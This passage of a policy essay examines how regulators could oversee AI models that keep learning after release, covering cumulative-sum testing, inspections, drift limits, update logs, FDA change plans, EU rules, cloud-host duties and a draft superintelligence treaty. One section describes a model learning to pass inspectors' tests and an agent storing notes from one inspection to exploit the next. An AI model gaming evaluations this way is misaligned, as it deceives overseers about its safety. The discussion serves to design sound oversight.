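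METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed the acceleration threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

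That dispute was about the pace of research rather than the drift of one model, but a similar dispute could arise over any numerical trigger. The company taking the measurement may also have a reason to prefer one answer. Williams and Freund explain that crossing a threshold under Anthropic's earlier policy could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

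### Adding up many noisy results

A developer that tests every version does not have to judge each result separately. It can use a cumulative-sum test, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s to monitor factory production. After each test, the developer updates a running total:

new total = old total + (score − reference score − allowance).

If the total falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero. The allowance is a small margin that keeps random fluctuations from adding up. When the total passes a chosen limit, the developer must carry out a full assessment.

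Suppose the reference version scores 50%, the allowance is 0.5 points and the limit is 10 points. Each day's version answers 1,000 questions, so its score is typically off by about 1.6 points through chance alone. With invented scores, the first five days might look like this:

| Day | Score | Score − 50.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 49.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 52.4 | +1.9 | 2.0 |
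| 4 | 50.8 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 52.1 | +1.6 | 3.9 |

None of these scores is remarkable on its own. But if the model has improved by one point, the total will pass 10 after about 19 tests on average. That takes about 19,000 questions spread over 19 versions, whereas the direct comparison needed 39,000 for each version. If the model has not improved, a false alarm will occur about once in 540 tests, or roughly every 18 months.

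The method also works when a model improves steadily. If accuracy rises by 0.05 points a day, the total will pass 10 after about a month. The true gain by then is 1.5 points, which is less than the typical error of a single day's test.

The reference score has to be accurate, because an error of half a point could cancel out the allowance. The developer can use a very long test to measure it, since each reference version needs only one. The developer should keep a second total for declines, such as a falling refusal rate. A cumulative sum can detect change only in what the daily test covers, and it stops being useful for measuring gains once the model answers nearly every question correctly.

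### Regular inspections

Dwarkesh Patel proposes a trigger that needs no measurement. If governments want to evaluate the companies' models, he thinks they should inspect them every month or quarter instead of concentrating on the moment between training and deployment.

An inspection on a fixed date can find any accumulated change, whether it came from the weights, stored memory or new tools, and nobody has to decide whether the model is new. The main problem is the time inspections take. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so full monthly inspections would be almost continuous. Quarterly inspections are more realistic, but Anthropic found a three-month interval too short even for its own staff. A regulator could instead combine a light monthly check with a full inspection once or twice a year.

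Inspections can also come too late. With quarterly visits, a dangerous ability that appeared at a random time would exist for an average of about 45 days before the next inspection, and results might take another four weeks. Some visits should be unannounced, so that a developer cannot hold back risky updates until the inspectors have left.

How much inspectors can find depends on what they are allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

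METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with this access, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The review covered the models Anthropic had on July 15 and came out on November 5, 16 weeks later, by which time a fast-changing model could be quite different.

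### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If the model drifted too far, the developer would automatically have to evaluate it again. This could detect changes between inspections, and it would take little work if a computer could calculate the distance after each update. However, the initiative does not say what to measure, and each obvious choice has a weakness.

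Weights are the easiest thing to compare, but the size of a change in them doesn't show what effect it has. Training on code removed most of one small model's refusals and barely affected another's. If an agent learns through stored notes, comparing its weights before and after would always show zero change.

Comparing the two versions' output probabilities is more informative. *RL's Razor* found that the shift in these probabilities predicted how much a model had forgotten. But an average over many requests can hide a large change in a few of them. If the model gave completely different answers to one request in 10,000, the average would hardly move, even if all those requests were about weapons. A developer would need to measure the shift separately on the requests that matter most for safety.

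Test scores come closest to what a regulator cares about, but noise is again a problem. Any measure will also count improvements as drift. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests more often would move away from the tested version, so crossing the limit should lead to an assessment rather than an automatic ban.

### Update logs

The initiative also proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learns after release. If the model causes harm, investigators could use the logs to work out whether the fault came from the original training, the later learning or both.

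Keeping a record of every version need not be expensive. Cursor already calculates the difference between successive versions of Composer to send updates to its servers. If each difference takes up 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of the full model, a year of updates would take up about 88 terabytes, which is manageable for a company that runs models of this size.

An investigator could then rebuild any version and find out when a behaviour first appeared. The investigator could test the middle version, work out which half must contain the change, and repeat with that half, which would take about 11 tests for 1,750 versions. This works if the behaviour persisted once it appeared and the tests are reliable enough to detect it.

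Logs of the training data are harder to use. They could contain users' sessions and the reward for each, but nobody can tell what the model learned just by reading them. They may also contain customers' private code or conversations, and the longer a company keeps them, the greater the risk of a leak. Logs are more useful for a system that improves by adding notes to a text memory, because investigators can read each note.

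A log can prevent an incident only if somebody examines it in time. Before an incident, it is mostly useful for letting a regulator check other claims, such as how much computation the updates used in total.

### Checks on internal mechanisms

Tests of behaviour can cover only a tiny share of the requests a model might receive. Interpretability research might get around this by identifying the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. If researchers found 50 features, or patterns of internal activity, that together make a model refuse harmful requests, the developer could check those 50 after each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks such checks might give early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably while the model still passed most of its tests.

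Current interpretability methods describe a model whose weights are fixed, and researchers do not yet have a mature way to follow a feature through a long series of updates. If a feature involved in refusal disappeared, the model might have lost its ability to refuse, or it might have started to refuse by some other means.

Finding the feature intact would not prove the model safe either. Some fine-tuned audio models could still detect harmful requests but refused them less often, so a check on the detection mechanism alone would have passed them. Checks on refusal mechanisms would also miss CodeBot's growing knowledge of hacking, unless researchers knew which features to look for.

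The initiative suggests that developers could make monitoring easier by building models with one part that holds safety behaviour and stays fixed, and another that learns. But everything the model learns later then has to fit the fixed part, which Baseten argues is a problem with frozen signals in general.

### When the model learns the test

Repeated tests can change the system they are meant to measure. As in the CodeBot example, a model that trains on the inspectors' sessions may learn to pass their tests without becoming safer. An agent with stored memory could do this faster by saving notes from the first inspection and retrieving them in the second.

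To keep the live system from learning from the tests, the evaluator can make a private copy of the whole system, including its memory, run the tests on the copy and delete it afterwards. Questions can still leak in other ways, for instance if somebody publishes them on a web page that the developer later collects as training data.

An evaluator can check whether test questions have leaked by mixing old questions with new ones of equal difficulty. If the model does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen them before. But this takes a steady supply of new questions, which are expensive when only specialists can write them. It also conflicts with the easiest way to reduce noise, which is to give every version of the model the same questions. A sensible compromise would be to reuse questions for frequent light tests and save new ones for full assessments.

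### Should lawmakers wait?

Patel argues that gradual learning is a reason not to write AI safety rules into law now. If models soon change every day, a law built around checks before deployment would entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive approach. Patel says nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten.

The history of Anthropic's policy supports part of this argument. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In that time it doubled the interval between tests, stopped specifying evaluations in advance because its best tests changed too often, and then abandoned the fourfold rule. If a legislature had copied the 2023 version into law, Anthropic would have considered parts of it obsolete about a year later.

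But this is only an argument against putting such details into a statute. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves much of the procedure to a Code that is easier to revise. The Code's six-month limit is already a version of Patel's proposal, though its interval is twice the longest he proposes.

Patel's own proposal would probably also need a law, because companies could otherwise refuse the monthly visits from government inspectors. METR's experience with redactions illustrates how much control a company keeps when it grants access voluntarily.

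Waiting is also risky. Patel himself expects competition to push laboratories towards models that learn from use, and if he is right, the change could spread faster than a legislature can respond. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought continual learning in the leading models was still fairly far off by AI standards, and wanted to use the time to develop oversight methods.

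A law passed now could require a fixed reference version, set a maximum time between full assessments, and give inspectors a right of access. It could let a regulator choose, and later revise, the tests and the size of the change that triggers them.

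## Approving future changes in advance, as medical device rules do

Medical device regulators can already approve a series of updates at once. Software that reads scans may improve if its manufacturer retrains it on data from new patients, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

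The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The plans are optional, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. In August 2026, the IMDRF, an international forum of national regulators, published common principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### What a plan contains

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 version explains each part in detail.

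In the description, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Every change must stay within the device's original intended use.

The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

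The third part weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that manufacturers must implement changes exactly as planned. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or go to court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

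One of the FDA's invented examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it detects nearly as many real emergencies as before. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs new authorisation to offer the monitor for that purpose, because the plan did not include a way to test predictions.

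### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, doctors use its output as additional information when they refer patients for further assessment.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. Under its plan, the company had to show that version 2 did not fall ten or more percentage points below version 1.

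| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both confidence intervals lie above −10. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, only three more than version 1, so the test does not show that version 2 is better. Version 1 is still used for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

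With a margin this wide, the comparison with the original version is essential, because small losses from one update to the next could otherwise add up.

IMVARIA updated Fibresolve in a single planned step, and other AI devices also normally change in steps. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI that changes after approval, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, so there could be an exception, but continuous learning is clearly not normal practice. The agency is willing to consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. There is therefore experience of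 using change plans for occasional updates, but not for a loop like Cursor's.

### The EU's rule for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" systems, a different category from general-purpose models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as recruitment, education or the safety of a regulated product. Before selling one, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification legally makes it a new system, which the provider must assess again.

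The EU accepts continuous learning in principle. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 applies this to systems that adapt automatically.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes loosely, so that almost any update counts as planned. On CERRE's stricter reading, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

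Suppose an employer retrains a recruitment system every year on the latest applications. Even if the provider planned the retraining, the new version could rank women or older applicants lower than before. A plan that mentions only the retraining does little to protect them. The plan also needs to limit how much the results for each group may change.

Article 15(4) addresses a related risk, that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and must address any resulting feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system might learn from how well the people it recommended perform at work. If it wrongly ranks one group low, employers will hire few people from that group, and the system will receive little evidence of its mistake.

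No provider has to comply with either article yet. CERRE reports that EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028, and the EU adopted the amendments in July 2026. The FDA's system is therefore the better source of practical experience for now.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to plan for

Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can check the answer. In the study, doctors had lung tissue to support the diagnosis for about 95% of patients. A general-purpose model answers questions on almost any subject, and no single outcome shows whether an update has made it better or worse. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack the assessed baseline that the EU's rule for high-risk systems depends on.

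A company that turns a general-purpose model into a recruitment tool has a defined use for it, and could write a change plan for the tool. But if the developer updates the underlying model every few hours, the company would have to plan for changes that it neither makes nor sees. CERRE describes a similar problem with four connected systems in a hospital. One system estimates how risky an operation is, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm. A planned update that improves the first system can make the alarm less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm.

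New abilities are also harder to contain in a general-purpose model. In the FDA's example, the monitor's unexpected ability to predict instability has little effect until the manufacturer builds it into the product. But if a general-purpose model learns to find security flaws, users can ask it to do so even if the developer hasn't noticed or advertised the ability.

Even in medicine, regulators have not settled when a general model counts as a device. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a petition to the FDA about whether a model that handles images and text is itself a device if its maker expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data.

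These differences rule out a direct copy of the FDA's system. A plan for a general-purpose model could still specify what the model must not become able or willing to do, such as give meaningful help with a biological weapon, without defining everything the model is for. Such a plan would mainly ensure that certain abilities stay below a limit and that safeguards do not weaken, whereas a device plan mainly ensures that the product remains good enough.

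Such a plan would provide less assurance than a device plan, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance or test reliably for all the listed ones. Plans for specialised products are easier to write. Composer, for example, has a fairly well-defined job, and Cursor can measure whether users keep the code Composer writes. A regulator that wanted to try change plans outside medicine could sensibly start with products like that.

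### A plan for a model that changes every five hours

The plan below is a sketch with invented figures. The reference version is again the last one to pass a full assessment.

| | Permitted under the plan | Requires new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sessions from two named products, excluding safety tests | A new source of data |
| Reward | The formula that the regulator reviewed | A different formula |
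| Dangerous abilities | A gain of less than 5 points over the reference version on each test | A larger gain |
| Refusals of harmful requests | A fall of less than 2 points from the reference version | A larger fall |
| Tools and memory | Those included in the last full assessment | New tools or a new kind of memory |
| Returning to an earlier version | Allowed at any time | Not applicable |

The plan has to cover the reward as well as the data, because a model can learn bad behaviour from harmless sessions. But approval should not delay repairs. Cursor had to correct Composer's rewards twice, and a long wait for permission would have left users with a faulty model. Under this plan, the developer could immediately return to an earlier version, then apply to change the reward. IMDRF expects revised plans will usually need new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor revisions without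 it.

For dangerous abilities, the developer should have to show that the gain is below the limit. A test that fails to find a larger gain should not be enough. China's device rules, for example, treat retraining on new data as a minor change unless performance differs to a statistically significant degree from the last registered version. A small test rarely finds such a difference, so a manufacturer can benefit from testing less.

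The Fibresolve test put the burden on the company, since an imprecise result would have made its confidence interval too wide to pass. A regulator could apply the same method to gains. Suppose the reference version and the new one each answer 2,000 different questions from a hacking test and get about half of them right. For a one-sided 95% confidence bound, the margin of error is

1.645 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

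With a limit of 5 points, the developer could release the new version only if its measured gain was below 2.4 points. On a 500-question test, the margin would be 5.2 points, and the developer would have to delay even a version with no measured gain. This would give the developer a good reason to build larger and more precise tests.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that a model passes by luck. A model whose true gain is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the developer tests a new such candidate every five hours, with fresh questions each time, the chance that at least one of 14 passes within three days is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The developer should therefore have to stop the loop after a failure and find the cause before submitting another candidate.

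A developer that returns to an earlier version of a model also has to restore that version's stored memory, or the old model could read notes that the faulty version wrote and repeat its mistakes. The developer should also practise the procedure because it can take time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. The FDA asks device manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for going back to an earlier version.

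The regulator's speed may be the hardest constraint. The FDA (2025) received IMVARIA's application for Fibresolve, which included a change plan, on June 30, 2025 and cleared it on November 7, 130 days later. A model that improves by 0.1% a day would gain about 14% in that time. If its plan allowed a gain of only 5%, the developer would have to stop updating it for months or apply for the next approval long before it was needed. Unless the regulator could work much faster, it would have to choose between long pauses and a limit loose enough to allow a considerable gain.

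## Regulating the developer, the host and the user

A change plan still depends on a reference version of the model and a limit on how far later versions may differ from it. Regulators can avoid comparing versions by placing duties on the company that develops the model or the company whose computers run it, or by measuring how much computation people use to run it.

| | What triggers the duty | Who observes it | Weight updates noticed? | Stored memory noticed? |
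|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | The company's spending or revenue | The company, its auditors and the regulator | Yes, if the developer tests for their effects | Yes, if the developer runs the memory |
| Rules for hosts | A very large cluster of chips, or a restricted customer | The company that rents out the chips | Only as ordinary use of chips | No |
| Measuring computation in service | An amount of use | The company that serves the model | Not from the amount alone | Only through logs of what the agent retrieves |

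### Duties that follow a company's spending

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company because of its size or activities, regardless of which models it is working on. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

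Some writers compare AI developers with banks. A medicine does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A frozen model is more like the medicine, and a model that changes every few hours is more like the bank's service.

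A covered developer might have to report regularly on whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool. Small updates would not need separate reports, but if a hundred of them together produced a major new ability, the developer would have to include that ability in its next regular report. The same would apply to gains from stored memory.

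Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer spending over training compute as the trigger for regulation, partly because it is hard to say which computation counts as training when a model learns in use. They are also wary of using dangerous abilities as the trigger, since a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

The reports would contain only what the developer had found, so they would be no better than its tests. A company might also try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious. They have no good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. Gradual improvement makes this gap more serious because improving an existing model can be cheap. Thomson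 Reuters spent about $40 million on its whole retraining programme, a twenty-fifth of the proposed threshold.

American state laws combine the two kinds of trigger. New York's RAISE Act now has the same triggers as California's SB 53: a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, for the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue figure replaced a test based on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

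The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill for federal rules, also starts from a 10²⁶ model but adds tiers based on revenue and spending. A developer enters the "large" tier if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would then need an annual independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

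The bill would cover some kinds of gradual change better than others. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives adding a feature as an example, so a new memory function could count. A long series of weight updates might not count if the developer kept offering the model in the same way. The Commerce Department would have to write more detailed criteria within 180 days, and for the largest developers, the verifier's continuing access would partly make up for the gap in coverage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September 2026.

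A company could also spend billions on memory and tools for a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP without entering any tier. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this gap by defining frontier AI as models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. But that definition requires measuring performance, which is harder than checking a company's accounts.

### What a cloud host can see

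Cloud hosts rent out computers in their data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order required them to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours, so the rule was suited to finding large training runs.

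It would not have found a loop of small updates. The loop in the earlier illustration used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, which averages

1.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

This is nearly 2,000 times below the reporting level. About 170 A100 chips could do the work at their rated speed, or several hundred at real training speeds.

Other American rules and proposals focus on who rents the chips. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, still a proposal in March 2025, would have required hosts to verify customers' identities and report large training runs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that hosts would have had to judge for themselves whether a customer might be training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. In practice, the government has imposed identity checks case by case through export licences for chips, according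 to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

A bill in the House of Representatives (2026) would require American hosts to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI in their data centres. The Cloud Security Act, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let hosts report suspected misuse voluntarily. In November 2026, the government issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third countries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around export controls by renting chips.

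These measures all depend mainly on the customer's identity, the chips' location or the size of a training run, so a host would have little to report about an American company that improved its product slightly every day. At the state level, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on hosts, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The RAISE Act expressly excludes companies that only host models developed by others, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

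Stored memory is even harder for a host to notice. An agent's notes take up little space and look like ordinary customer files, which a host normally has no reason to read.

### Measuring computation in service

A company that serves a model to users can see more than a company that only rents out chips. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI when models are served to users, including counting tokens, limiting customers' use and shutting a system down. For 15 of them, at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already uses the underlying technology commercially. Commercial use doesn't mean that the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

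Providers already record and charge for the input and output tokens in each request. A regulator could require a review when a model's monthly token use passes a set amount.

A limit on use could detect a system that gets better results by thinking longer or making more attempts, but it is a poor measure of learning because an agent may need less computation as it improves. The agent in the earlier database example needed far fewer queries once it had stored what it learned. Ansari also warns that any fixed limit would become outdated as models became more efficient, and that heavy use spread across many small deployments might never reach the limit in any of them.

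Attestation comes closer to detecting gradual change. Secure hardware produces a cryptographic record of which model is running, so an inspector can tell whether the weights have changed. Ansari thinks providers could offer this within two to three years. For a model updated every five hours, however, the record would change just as often and wouldn't show which changes mattered.

For memory, the nearest mechanism is a retrieval log, which records the documents a system found and the text it passed to the model. All four providers offer some version of this. But nobody can prove that a log is unaltered, and an agent that reads notes with its own software may leave no entry in the provider's log.

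Most of these mechanisms work only if the provider cooperates. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against an unsophisticated user, but none against a state that runs its own servers. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the refusals trained into it, but controls outside the model, such as account limits and separate filters, may still work.

### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

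Wilf-Townsend raises an objection that also applies to company-level rules. If users can change models in lasting ways, some control moves from the laboratories to people who know much less. Rules about how a laboratory trains and tests its models then cover less of what determines how the models behave.

In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the resulting tool. Over time, the tool learns from how the agent uses it and begins to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent does not intend this and may not know how to prevent it. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of the three should be liable.

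The software company should probably bear most of the liability. It chose to sell a tool that keeps learning in an industry where discrimination is a known risk, and it can test each copy with invented applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's race.

The agent has data only from real clients. Suppose the tool refuses 10% of one group and 5% of another, and the groups are otherwise alike. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, the agent would need about 430 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the tool would have wrongly turned away about 20 people.

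A rejected client should still be able to claim compensation from the agent, who made the decision, without first working out whose software was at fault. The agent could then recover the cost from the software company, unless the agent had ignored warnings or deliberately taught the tool to discriminate. The developer should share the cost if it supplied the learning mechanism and failed to warn customers that use could undo its safeguards. A court would need the original version and a log of updates to settle such a dispute.

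Liability works less well against deliberate misuse. Wilf-Townsend notes that the people responsible may be hard to find or unable to pay. No company could adequately compensate the victims of a biological attack either, so the most serious risks also need rules that apply before any harm occurs.

### When the developer still hosts the copies

Users can change a model without gaining control of it. Composer's users influence it through their reactions, but Cursor sets the rewards, tests each version and can restore an old one. A developer that kept a separate adapter for each customer could do the same for every copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on every system a developer deploys, which would include those copies. Wilf-Townsend's objection is therefore much stronger against rules that cover only a company's conduct before release.

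However, a developer that can control a copy may not know what the copy has learned. A developer with 100,000 customers could run quick tests on every copy but not full evaluations, so it would have to limit in advance what the copies could learn, for example by blocking updates that weaken refusals. Wilf-Townsend also expects regulators to consider rules on how developers allow their models to change.

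Stored memory can be outside the developer's control even when the developer controls the model. Many coding agents keep their notes on the programmer's computer. The developer's servers process a note whenever the agent sends it to the model, but the developer may have agreed not to keep the text. OpenAI, for instance, offers some customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, according to Ansari.

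### Openly released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, connect it to a memory and run it without telling the developer. The developer cannot restore an earlier version on other people's computers or count the copies. Cursor could turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer because Moonshot had released the weights.

A host may still be involved. Composer's weights take up about a terabyte, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so most people who want to run a model that size have to rent chips. Rules for hosts could therefore cover much of the use of the largest open models. Smaller models can run on personal computers, where Ansari finds no shared point where anyone could monitor them. The remaining option is to regulate the chips themselves.

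The developer's last good opportunity to act is before release. Under the House of Representatives bill, releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. The assessment should consider what users could turn the model into, since even harmless training can remove most of a model's refusals. To find out, the developer could fine-tune the model, add memory and tools, and test the results.

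If dangerous abilities spread widely anyway, governments might consider strict rules on possessing or using powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They see a better case for investing massively in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using the most advanced AI.

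### The privacy cost of checking each copy

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that rules based on pre-training had the advantage of keeping burdens off ordinary users. Checks on individual copies would affect users directly. A copy that has learned from a doctor's work may hold patients' details in its notes or weights, and an inspector who reads its memory will read those too. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs.

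Providers already do some monitoring to detect misuse. OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps prompts and responses on its cloud platform for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy. Giving a government routine access to such logs would be a much larger intrusion.

Inspectors can often avoid reading private material. In the insurance example, submitting invented applications would reveal the discrimination. Ansari notes that secure hardware could in principle keep requests private while still producing evidence for a regulator, though there is no legal framework yet for requiring this. Tests with invented cases find only the problems that inspectors think to look for. Somebody may have to examine the sessions a copy learned from to find out why it changed, and a regulator could reserve that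 step for copies that fail a test.

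## What gradual improvement means for a ban on superintelligence

Some people want governments to stop AI development before it produces superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban needs a limit that no system may exceed. A company planning a large training run can decide in advance to stay below that limit, but a system that improves slightly every day could exceed it while in ordinary use, without anyone having decided to let it.

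The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Statement gives no threshold for when the ban would apply and no way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence.

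Naming only the outcome has the advantage of covering every route to superintelligence, including stored memory, which compute thresholds miss. But a government could not enforce the Statement as it stands. A system might be far better than any human at hacking and AI research while still worse at a few other tasks, and a government that waited for it to master those would act much too late. The two conditions also work best when a developer has to ask permission before starting, and there is no obvious time to ask when a product changes every few hours.

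### Compute limits in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that shows what such a prohibition could look like. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a tenth of the EU's threshold), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models could stay in use, even though many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

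The treaty would also limit post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. Without this limit, developers could keep improving models from before the agreement, many of which have openly available weights. The limit is low enough to stop some important advances. If a model were trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and reinforcement learning used a fifth as much computation as pre-training, as it did for R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning would take nearly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. But some techniques that need less computation, such as the fine-tuning that taught Toolformer to use tools, would fall well below the limit.

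The treaty's effect on a model that learns in use depends on whether inspectors add up its updates. In the earlier illustration, each update took 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so no single update would need approval. Added together, they would pass 10²² FLOP on the 11th update, after a little over two days, and the post-training limit on the 105th, after about three weeks. The treaty could stop this loop almost immediately or allow it to run indefinitely. Adding up the updates fits the purpose of the limit much better.

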